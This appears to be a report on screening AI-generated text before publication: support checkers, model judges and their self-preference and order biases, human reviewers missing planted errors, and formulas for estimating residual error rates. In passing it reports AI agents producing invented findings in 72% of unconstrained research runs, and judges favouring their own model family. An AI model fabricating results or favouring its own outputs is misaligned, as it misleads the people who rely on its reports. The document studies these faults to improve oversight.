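The wording of a prompt can change how readily a model rejects text, much as an explicit threshold would. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test of whether models can recognise good research proposals, an aggressively critical prompt led GPT-5.4 to reject every sound proposal, while Claude Opus 4.6 rejected about a third. A new model version can also change the balance between false alarms and missed problems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that when reviewing scientific papers, GPT-5.4 made fewer unjustified criticisms than GPT-5.2 but also found fewer of the real problems (26.6% against 32.3%).

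### How accurate support checkers are

The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims caught and the share of supported claims accepted. Guessing would score 50%. On the full test, GauntletScore scored 79.5%, matching nimble-v4-max, the best published system as of 15 November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, but they have published its verdict on every claim, so others can verify the score. Its advantage over a single strong model is doubtful, because on the sample it scored 80.0% and Reader C alone scored 79.6%, a gap that could be due to chance.

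The average combines very different results for different kinds of text. GauntletScore caught 91% of unsupported claims in RAGTruth, one of the eleven datasets, but only 58% in news summaries, which often contain a single wrong detail among several correct sentences. It still caught more of the 57 unsupported summaries than Reader A did, 33 compared with 21. Much of the improvement came from reading the summaries one sentence at a time, which supports the claim-by-claim approach. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, no leading system scored above 61%.

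Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels, since parts of LLM-AggreFact are among the benchmarks with averaging bias. The checkers' real accuracy could therefore be somewhat higher or lower than their scores.

GauntletScore also includes a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. It stopped 29 unsupported claims that the models would have passed, but also 107 supported ones. Hobbs and Hinson adopted the rule because it seemed to help in development, so a rule that looks harmless in a trial is worth checking again in use.

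Prompts affect accuracy too. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tested older models on claims from the same eleven datasets. GPT-4o averaged about 84 points with plain instructions and 89 when the prompt included a few worked examples, while the much smaller MiniCheck averaged 86. These scores are higher than any on the 2026 leaderboard, so the claims were presumably selected or scored differently. Adding examples takes little effort, and a publisher can draw them from its own rejected drafts.

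Two checkers can accept nearly the same share of claims and still disagree about which ones. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), one checker accepted 51.2% of 9,226 claims and another accepted 52.1%, but they gave the same verdict on only 74.9%.

### Model judges

A model judge needs no training data. A developer writes a prompt containing the record, the draft, the criteria and the required answer format. For the kettle, the criteria might be that the record supports every statement, the safety note is present, there are no superlatives and every sentence is about the product. *FaithLens* (2025), a study of how to detect unsupported claims, includes a prompt that defines a claim as consistent if the document supports all the information in it. The model must give a short explanation followed by "Yes" or "No". Software extracts the answer and publishes or stops the draft. If the provider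 supplies token probabilities, the developer can also use the probability of "Yes" as a finer score and set a threshold on it.

A judge can cover omissions, tone and policy in one prompt, and the developer can change the criteria in a minute. Amazon's advertising system includes a judge alongside its rules. It is hard to know how much a judge misses, and researchers have studied this by planting errors in research papers.

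In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro insert errors that undermined the central claims of machine-learning papers. This gave them 713 papers with one known error each. Five models then read the papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages in order of importance. GPT-5 did best, but it listed the planted error in only 39.1% of cases and ranked it first in 9.0%. The test is hard by design because the researchers discarded any error that the model could find again after inserting it. Filtering removed over 90% of the errors GPT-5 had inserted.

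Newer models have done better on other sets of planted errors, but the sets differ in difficulty, so the scores are hard to compare. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers.

| Test | Published | Best model | Method | Errors found |
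|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | November 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten passages per paper | 39.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | One prompt for the whole paper | 59.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | One passage at a time | 71.6% |
| Litvak | November 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Whole paper | 71% |

Working through the text in small pieces helped, as it did with support checks. GPT-5.5 read each passage with its neighbours and a running summary of the paper, so it could still notice a contradiction with an earlier section. It found 85% of the errors in experimental design this way, but only 47% of small changes to equations, such as a flipped sign or a different number. That is a good reason to keep a rule that checks the kettle's capacity even if a judge also reads the draft.

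Omissions were the hardest errors to find. Litvak's eleven system configurations together found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Omissions should be easier to catch in product descriptions, because the judge's prompt can list what must be present.

These tests measure the share of errors that models catch but provide little information about false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find Litvak's 71 errors, and nobody checked how many of the others were justified. Nguyen and colleagues also ran a public review tool, using the older Claude Opus 4.6, and sorted the 283 comments that users voted down. The most common reason, in 109 cases, was that the comment described a problem that didn't exist.

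### A filter that missed misleading marketing

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, audited a system that generated 3,500 marketing items a day and passed them through a safety filter. The filter blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful outputs. But it let through 34% (about 51) of 150 test statements written to be technically true and still deceptive.

Paul and Nandy call the system an enterprise deployment and report its daily volume and the results of a manual audit, so it was probably live. They don't name the operator, so outsiders cannot confirm this. The 34% measures the filter on deliberately difficult examples, and the share of misleading text among the 3,500 daily items could be far lower. They also don't report how the filter worked or how many sound texts it stopped.

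The gap between the two results still matters, because a shop is much more likely to publish a misleading claim than an overtly harmful one. For example, a judge looking for false statements may pass the kettle's misleading "two-year warranty", because a warranty exists and lasts two years. The shop could instead have the judge write down what a customer would conclude ("the warranty covers the whole kettle") and run the support check on that. This seems promising for the warranty, but Paul and Nandy did not test this kind of remedy.

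### Known faults of judges, and what helps

**Bias towards a judge's own model family.** In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) choose between pairs of answers. To separate favouritism from quality, they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Gemma's answers won 54.3% of comparisons when Gemma was the judge and 45.9% on average with the other three. All four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiar wording may explain part of this, since text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict.

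*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 20 language models preferred their own answers to others of equal quality. Stronger models were often no less biased. Having the models compare one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different model family than the generator, although the two may still share blind spots. Another option is a panel of judges from several families. Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of judges changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel, but this does not show that the balanced panel was right more often. Neither study measured how many faulty drafts a judge would pass because of favouritism, so the effect on published text is uncertain.

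When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, 55.4% of the verdicts reversed. Anyone using a language model judge to choose between two drafts should therefore run the comparison in both orders and treat a reversal as a tie.

A judge may separate excellent texts from terrible ones and still be of little use near the threshold, because its scores can bunch together. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that scores clustered near the top of the scale, were often tied, and changed between runs. Other judges rarely give high marks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of essay marking, 36.3% of the reference marks were at levels 4 and 5, but none of five judges put more than 9.3% of its marks there for any trait.

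Calibration against human scores can correct a judge that is too harsh or too lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that two models whose scores tracked human marks equally well differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Calibrating a judge on 30 to 100 human-marked essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove. Averaging repeated scores made them more stable but no more accurate. Calibration cannot separate two drafts that the judge scored the same.

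Narrower questions help with that. In the same study, a good impression on one criterion tended to raise the scores on others, and scoring each criterion in a separate call halved this effect. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that LLM judges agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5. For the kettle, separate yes-or-no questions about the warranty, the safety note and superlatives are probably more useful than a single mark out of ten.

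A calibrated threshold can go out of date. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that upgrading to a newer version of a model shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts in the study, so a shop could keep a similar set of descriptions and rescore it after every update.

Like rules, support checkers need a complete and correct source record, because they compare a draft only with the source they are given. A model judge might flag an implausible value based on its training, but that knowledge is unreliable for a new product. The remedy is again to check against an independent source, which more than doubled the share of wrong answers caught in the earlier test on company filings. The validator in that test only matched numbers, but a model that checks drafts against a faulty source would have the same problem.

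Web search could supply missing facts, though it could also introduce unreliable information. GauntletScore normally searches the web and public records, but Hobbs and Hinson turned off searching because the benchmark supplies a document for each claim. Their results therefore don't show whether searching makes the checker more accurate.

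## How people screen drafts, and which errors they miss

Rules apply to every draft in the same way, but a human reviewer may compare one text with its source record line by line and skim the next. The published texts won't show which one the reviewer checked more closely.

### What a reviewer does

Without the source record, a reviewer can fix the kettle draft's grammar, superlative and stray sentence about tea, but not the wrong capacity or the overstated warranty, however carefully they read. With the record at hand, the order of work matters too. A workable order for the kettle would be:

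1. Read the record before the draft, and note what the description has to include.
2. Look for each of those items in the draft. (The safety note is missing.)
3. Compare every number, name and condition in the draft with the record. (The capacity and the warranty are wrong.)
4. Mark every claim that the record doesn't mention. (The boiling time has no source.)
5. Read the draft again for grammar, relevance and policy.

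Most people would probably start with step 5, because it is ordinary reading. But it finds the least harmful errors, and a reviewer who has just fixed a grammar mistake may feel that the checking is done.

The reviewer then accepts, edits or rejects the draft. Reviewers should also be able to record that they cannot confirm a claim, such as the boiling time, but they may be reluctant to. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that wrong advice from an AI made participants less willing to admit that they didn't know an answer, even when they were rewarded for accuracy. The AI was almost always wrong by design, so a mostly reliable one could have a different effect. A "cannot confirm" button next to "accept" and "reject" would at least make it easy for reviewers to admit that they don't know.

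A clinician reviewing an AI scribe's note can check it partly from memory, because they were in the room. Some products delete the recording and the transcript automatically, as O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *For the record*, a review of AI scribes. This protects the patient's privacy but leaves a later reviewer with nothing to check the note against.

Clinicians reject many drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in live trials and a near-universal need for edits before sending. A high rejection rate doesn't show that clinicians are catching errors, because they may discard a draft that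 is too long or that answers a message needing no reply.

The time allowed per text limits how much reviewers can check. At one minute each, about 60 people would need a full eight-hour shift to read the descriptions that JD.com's first system uploaded on its busiest day, and a minute is barely enough for the five steps above.

### Dictated notes before AI scribes

O'Kane and colleagues write that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied dictated notes rather than text composed by a language model. Physicians at two American health organisations dictated the notes in 2016, and speech recognition software turned the recordings into text. A professional transcriptionist edited the text,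 and the physician then reviewed and signed it.

The researchers carefully transcribed 217 recordings themselves and compared each version of the note with these transcripts. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit.

| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
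|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition output | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

Transcriptionists cut the number of significant errors by 91%, and physicians then cut the remaining number by about half. The physicians had the harder task because the obvious errors were already gone. They probably also had less to check the text against. A transcriptionist normally edits while listening to the recording, but half the physicians signed their notes more than 23 hours after the text came back, presumably relying on memory.

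The fall from 63.6% to 7.8% mostly reflects editing by a trained transcriptionist rather than the physician's check. The older figures therefore apply only in part to AI scribes, which usually have no transcriptionist and leave the physician as the only reader. O'Kane and colleagues do mention one service that adds a human scribe's review.

### Doctors who sent faulty replies

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss in text from a language model by giving them drafts with known errors. Biro and colleagues published such a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, and both Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarise it. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to messages from fictitious patients and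 could edit each reply before "sending" it.

Four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed emergencies. One overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and the other attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when the child had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

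At least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%) missed the error in each of the four faulty drafts. On average, they missed two thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% sent it unedited, so at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. An organisation that counts edited drafts as checked would therefore overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

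The physicians liked the tool. Nineteen of the 20 called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% considered them safe to use.

Twenty physicians and four errors are too few to give a precise catch rate, and doctors may take more care with real patients. Nobody in the study wrote replies from scratch, so it is also unclear how many would have overlooked the blood clot without a draft. Still, catching one error in three is poor for qualified people doing a familiar task, especially when more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty.

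Doctors who use AI scribes say they often correct the documents. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British general practitioners, 141 of whom used a scribe. Of these users, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documents. 41% said they corrected nearly all documents, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant, but 20 users (14%) reported errors with significant to critical implications.

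Since 86% of the users had the same product, Heidi Health, the software alone is unlikely to explain why some correct nearly everything and others almost nothing. Patients and settings differ, and some doctors rewrite for style. But some of the 16% may not be checking carefully. A survey cannot show whether this is so, because respondents can report only the errors they noticed.

### When checking makes people surer of a wrong answer

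Reviewers who are told to verify a text may still not doubt it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate.

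Researching the questions made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the checking had some value. But their final accuracy was 73–74%, and GPT-4's was 75%. On average, they would have done just as well by accepting every answer. Ten other people answered the questions with web searches alone and scored 73%. Two of those ten did better than any of the 106 participants who saw the AI's answers, though a group of ten is too small to show that seeing the answers did harm.

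Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants trusted the whole answer more whenever they found support for any part of it. Similarly, a reviewer who confirms the kettle's steel body and two-year period may trust the whole description and never check the boiling time.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their three experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set up to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

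In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. When participants consulted it and got a wrong answer, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time. Access raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

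The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people tend to give the same wrong answers without it. More than half of the unaided answers were wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of the harm.

The results of both studies are probably more relevant to reviewing articles or medical advice than to checking a product description against a database row. Like the participants, someone editing a product description sees a confident, plausible text before forming their own view, and has to make an effort to find the fault. But participants in the Wharton experiments had to work out the answers to puzzles without a source record, while a reviewer of the kettle draft can look up the capacity in seconds. They also only had to give an answer, whereas a reviewer's job is to find faults. The freelancers' task was closer to reviewing, but they had to find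 their own sources on unfamiliar subjects. For the kettle draft, the bigger risk is that the reviewer never opens the record.

### Why errors get past

Fluent text seems to invite trust, and the dictated notes offer some indirect evidence. Speech recognition often produced obvious nonsense, such as "driving an Academy" for "driving a Camry". It also produced errors that read perfectly well, such as a 17-year-old patient who became 70. Zhou and colleagues counted errors of each kind before and after the two reviews:

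| Kind of error | Speech recognition output | Signed note | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | 574 | 12 | 2.1% |
| Inserted words | 2,200 | 81 | 3.7% |
| Missing words | 2,829 | 133 | 4.7% |
| Wrong numbers | 214 | 10 | 4.7% |

Nonsense was about half as likely to remain after editing as a missing word or a wrong number. The shares are approximate, because editors can add errors of their own and there were only ten wrong numbers. But the pattern is consistent with people catching what looks odd. Language models rarely write nonsense, so more of their errors should be of the kinds that editors miss. Fluency itself may also make reviewers less careful, but that is still conjecture, because neither the simulation with physicians nor the Wharton experiments compared a fluent text with a clumsy one containing the same error.

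Omissions are hard to notice because the reviewer has to recall what should be there, as O'Kane and colleagues conclude from simulation studies of AI scribes. Only five of the 20 physicians noticed the overlooked ketoacidosis. In one dictated note, the physician prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed, but the software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it. The table gives weaker support, because missing words survived only slightly more often than inserted ones. That difference could be chance, and most of the missing words were probably trivial.

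Biro and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That is a conjecture too, because every physician saw the same proportion of faulty drafts, and testing it would take two groups with different proportions. The Wharton experiments show that people also miss errors when errors are common. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, yet participants who got more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Nobody had told them which answers were wrong, so they had no reason to become more careful.

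Reviewers probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, because they have good reason to trust the drafts. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the school's own account of the research, points out that deferring to an AI can be rational where it is more accurate than a person. If 995 of 1,000 drafts are sound, a reviewer who accepts them all unread will be right 99.5% of the time and finish early, and may never hear about the five faulty ones.

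Finally, people may miss errors because they have too much to review. About two thirds of the British doctors who used scribes (92 of 141) saw at least 26 patients a day. The New York system drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that got no response, which gave staff more to read. Recchia and colleagues cite an earlier research review that found people over-rely on automation more when their mental load is high.

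In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave tested time pressure by giving some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Hurried participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers no more often than the others did (72.3% against 74.6%), but they rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases, compared with 19.7% across all three experiments. A hurried reviewer may sense that something is wrong with a draft but fail to fix it, in which case rejecting the draft is safer than trying to repair it.

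### What could help reviewers

The most direct way to help a reviewer who doesn't open the record is to show it on the same screen, next to each claim. A support checker already pairs claims with the record, so the same software can display the matching words. The reviewer would see "2 years, heating element only" next to "a two-year warranty", and a blank next to the boiling time. The display should show the record's words and not just a tick or a link, because a reviewer could take a link as proof. If Recchia and colleagues are right about why confidence rose, partial support is what misleads people. A second list, with each required item next to the draft's wording, would show a blank beside the missing safety note.

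Highlighting changes helps when a new draft replaces an approved one. If a shop updates a kettle's description and only the colour has changed, the reviewer can check one word. But highlights also draw attention away from unchanged text, which may no longer be correct. Suppose the maker shortens the kettle's warranty from two years to one, and the new draft still says two. The software won't highlight the error because the text hasn't changed. A safer tool would also highlight every change in the product record.

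The same caution applies to highlighting claims that an automatic checker flags as doubtful. GauntletScore, the commercial fact-checker described earlier, missed more than a fifth of unsupported claims on its benchmark, and a reviewer who read only the highlighted sentences would miss them too. O'Kane and colleagues list automatic flags for unsupported content and likely omissions among possible future features of scribes. The omission flags look more useful, since omissions are the errors readers are least likely to find on their own.

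Checklists don't always help reviewers. Half of the freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. They were 73% accurate, compared with 74% for those without the questions. Subject experts judged that only about 40% of the questions would be useful to a layperson, so the result may reflect the poor quality of this checklist. A shop can write a better one for kettles because it knows in advance what every description has to contain.

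Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026), a newsletter compiled with the model Claude, reports a more favourable result from an experiment with 280 complete runs of AI-assisted economics research. AI agents working without constraints produced critical failures, such as invented findings, in 72% of runs. A system in which people committed to decisions in advance and made them in a set order reduced this to 16%. The system changed the research process as well as the checking, so a checklist added at the end might achieve much less.

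Reviewers may also do better if they see the case against a draft. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each discussed four questions with an older chatbot, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were more accurate when the chatbot's own answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly, so the result needs repeating. A shop could try this at little cost by having a second model write one sentence on the best reason to reject each draft, for the reviewer to read before deciding.

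In ordinary screening, reviewers rarely learn which errors they missed, because nobody else knows either. Planted test errors provide this feedback. The organisation adds drafts with known errors to the queue and tells reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. It also has the software block these drafts from publication, whatever the reviewer decides.

The third Wharton experiment suggests that such feedback could help. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they hadn't just become suspicious of every answer. But they still accepted most of the wrong ones.

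The experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't show which of them worked. Weak evidence from very different tasks suggests it was the feedback. Some of the freelancers were promised $15 for every correct answer but weren't told their results as they went along, and doing research still made them more confident in wrong answers. If feedback was what worked, a shop would gain more from showing reviewers their mistakes than from paying a bonus for accuracy.

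If reviewers have limited time for extra checks, an organisation can direct them to the drafts most likely to be wrong. In the British survey, 38% of scribe users saw more errors when several people were in the room, 35% when the patient had a complex history and 31% when the patient's main language was not English. A clinic could ask doctors to compare those notes with the transcript while it still exists, and accept a quicker check for a simple repeat visit.

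A second reader will catch some errors that the first one missed. Two trained annotators searched 33 of the dictated notes and found 329 errors between them, but they had only 171 in common. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were trivial, though 32 involved clinical information.

Additional readers help less with errors that most people miss. Fifteen of the 20 physicians left the error in the ketoacidosis draft uncorrected. Two physicians picked at random from the 20 would both have missed it 55% of the time, and three would all have missed it 40% of the time. Adding readers who have the same training and information is therefore an inefficient way to find such an error. A second reader would be more useful if they had different information, such as the recordings the transcriptionists had, and read the draft before seeing the first reader's verdict.

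## Estimating how many errors remain after checking

An organisation that uses rules, a model judge and reviewers still needs to know how many faulty texts it publishes. It can calculate this from three rates, or have someone re-check a sample of published texts.

### The formula

Let *p* be the share of drafts that are faulty, *r* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate of all the checks together. A faulty draft reaches readers if the checks miss it, so faulty published texts make up p(1 − r) of all drafts. A sound draft reaches readers unless a check wrongly stops it, so sound published texts make up (1 − p)(1 − f). The residual error rate is the faulty part of the total:

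```
residual error rate = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]
```

In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, p was 10%, r was 80% and f was 5%. The formula gives 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.855), or 2.3%, which matches the count of 20 faulty texts among 875.

When few drafts are faulty and false rejections are rare, the denominator is close to 1 and the residual error rate is roughly p(1 − r). Halving the share of drafts that are faulty then reduces the rate as much as halving the share of faulty drafts that the checks miss. False rejections raise the rate slightly because they remove sound texts from the published total but no faulty ones.

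Medicine uses the same calculation for diagnostic tests. The negative predictive value is the probability that a person with a negative result is healthy. If faulty texts take the place of ill people, the residual error rate is one minus that value. Ying, Maguire and colleagues (2020) warn in *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* against taking predictive values directly from a study that recruited a disproportionate number of ill people. The warning also applies to checkers tested on planted errors. If half the drafts in a test are faulty, a check with r at 80% and f at 5% will leave errors in 17% of the texts it passes. Perhaps 1% of a shop's real drafts are faulty, and the same check would leave errors in 0.2% of those it passes.

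The acceptance rate is the bottom of the fraction, and many combinations of p, r and f produce the same value. These three invented shops each accept 970 of 1,000 drafts:

| Shop | Faulty drafts | Faulty drafts stopped | Sound drafts stopped | Faulty texts published | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 7.2% |
| C | 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.5% |

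### Re-checking accepted and rejected texts

To tell these shops apart, someone has to re-check a random sample of the accepted texts against their source records. The faulty share of that sample estimates the residual error rate directly. A second sample, from the rejected texts, shows how many rejections were mistakes. Together with the acceptance rate, the two samples give the other three rates:

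```
a = acceptance rate
u = share of accepted texts that the re-check finds faulty
v = share of rejected texts that the re-check finds sound

p = a × u + (1 − a) × (1 − v)
r = (1 − a) × (1 − v) / p
f = (1 − a) × v / (1 − p)
```

A publisher that re-checks only the texts it accepted can learn what error rate remains, but not whether a low rate is due to good checks or good drafts. It also can't learn how much correct text it rejects.

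Meta samples both the posts people view on Facebook and Instagram and the posts it removes. Meta's *Prevalence* explains how the company estimates the share of views that went to content breaking its policies, and Meta's *Precision* explains how it estimates the share of its removals that were correct. Counting views gives more weight to posts that more people saw. A shop could likewise sample page views, since a wrong capacity misleads more customers if the kettle is popular.

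Meta samples some places more heavily because violations are more likely there. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a similar system that draws a new sample every day, concentrating on widely seen and high-risk content. A model labels the sample after being tested on items with verified labels.

When some groups are sampled more heavily than others, each group's error rate has to be weighted by the group's real size. Suppose a checker gives low scores to 10,000 of a shop's 100,000 descriptions, and re-checkers find errors in 10% of a sample from that group and 1% of an equal sample from the rest. Weighting by group size gives an overall error rate of 1.9%, but pooling the two samples would give 5.5%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of grouping on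 exam answers, using the confidence that models reported in their own answers. The confidence figures were unreliable as probabilities but still useful for forming groups. With 200 human labels, the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when sample sizes were proportional to group sizes, and by 4.6 points when every group got an equal sample.

### How much a clean sample proves

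A re-check that finds no errors doesn't show that there are none. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance that *n* random texts are all free of errors is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *q* gives about 3/*n*, so when a re-check finds no errors in *n* texts, the true rate could still be up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. The rule works for samples of more than 30.

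A publisher that re-reads 50 articles and finds no errors can't rule out an error rate of 6%. With no errors in 300 texts, the rate could still be 1%, and it takes 3,000 error-free texts to lower that limit to 0.1%. If the sample contains one error, the limit rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of texts checked. If a re-check finds six errors in 200 texts, the estimated rate is 3%, but the true rate could be from about 1.4% to 6.4%.

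The rule assumes that errors occur independently. Ying and colleagues show that treating a patient's two eyes as separate patients makes a result look more certain than it is, and texts generated from the same record raise the same problem. If 3,000 advertisements come from 200 search keywords and an error usually affects every advertisement for a keyword, the sample provides little more information than 200 independent texts would. The limit is then closer to 1.5% than to 0.1%.

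The rule also assumes that the re-checker makes no mistakes. A re-checker who notices only a third of errors, like the physicians who reviewed faulty replies to patients, could find none in 300 texts even if the true error rate was 3%. False alarms make the estimate too high. If 2% of texts are faulty, a re-checker who finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of sound texts will report an error rate of about 3%.

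### Using a judge to estimate the rate

A model judge could re-check far more texts than people can, but the share it rejects is not the share that is faulty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from medical screening. People first label a sample, which gives the judge's catch rate r and false rejection rate f. If the judge then rejects a share R of a larger batch, the faulty share is:

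```
p = (R − f) / (r − f)
```

If a judge rejects 12.5% of texts, with r at 80% and f at 5%, the estimated faulty share is 10%. The correction is much less reliable when errors are rare. If only 1% of texts are faulty, the same judge will reject 5.75% of them, and most of those will be sound. Measuring f as 4% instead of 5% would then give an estimated faulty share of 2.3%, and measuring it as 6% would give a negative number. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the estimate becomes unstable when a judge is poor at telling good texts from bad ones, because r − f is then small.

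Using a model as a judge may not save human work. Choi and colleagues found that calibrating a judge took fewer human labels than estimating accuracy directly for only 6 of 56 pairings of models on a text exam, and for none on an exam with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but calibrating it would have taken about four times as many labels as checking the answers directly.

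### Amazon's 150,000 advertisements

Amazon's June 2025 advertising study, *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, re-checked both accepted and rejected texts. For each search keyword, software looked up matching products, and Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, wrote 12 headlines and 3 descriptions. Most headlines exceeded the 30-character limit at first, so the team had the model write twice as many as needed and shorten them in a second step.

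The first version looked up products by similarity of meaning. For "Stanley Cup", it confused ice hockey with a brand of drinking cup. In a trial with about 3,000 keywords, reviewers rejected 15%, most often for irrelevance. The team then used the products that the shop's search page showed for each keyword, and the rejection rate fell to 2.79%.

The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the first appears to be a share of keywords, the second is a share of individual texts, and the team changed the style of the advertisements between the rounds. But the improvement was probably large, since the share of advertisements that didn't match the products on the page fell from 10% to 1%. If the rejection rates are taken at face value, a filter would have had to catch about 84% of the faulty texts, without stopping any sound ones, to reduce the rejection rate by the same amount.

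The improved version generated 150,000 texts for 10,000 keywords. Trained reviewers saw each text with its keyword and a product link, and accepted 97.21%. Most of the texts counted as faulty in this study were unsuitable rather than false. Nearly half of the rejections were for irrelevance and 22% were for being too specific. Only 14%, about 580 texts, were for exaggerated claims.

The researchers then re-checked a random sample of the reviewers' decisions and found that 3% of acceptances and 29% of rejections were wrong. They did not calculate a catch rate, but these figures are enough to estimate one:

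| Share of all 150,000 texts | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by reviewers | 2.92% | 94.29% | 97.21% |
| Rejected by reviewers | 1.98% | 0.81% | 2.79% |
| Total | 4.90% | 95.10% | 100% |

About 4.9% of the drafts were faulty, and the reviewers caught about 40% of those (1.98 of 4.90). About 3% of the approved texts were still faulty.

This estimate uses rounded, sampled figures, and the study doesn't give the sample size. Rounding the 3% alone could move the catch rate to anywhere between 37% and 45%. The range would be about 32% to 49% if the researchers re-checked 1,000 accepted texts, and about 19% to 67% if they re-checked only 100. Each keyword has 15 texts, so errors probably cluster, which would widen these ranges.

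The study reports that the reviewers were 96.29% accurate overall and concludes that their verdicts are trustworthy. But by the same figures, accepting all 150,000 texts without reading them would have been about 95.1% accurate.

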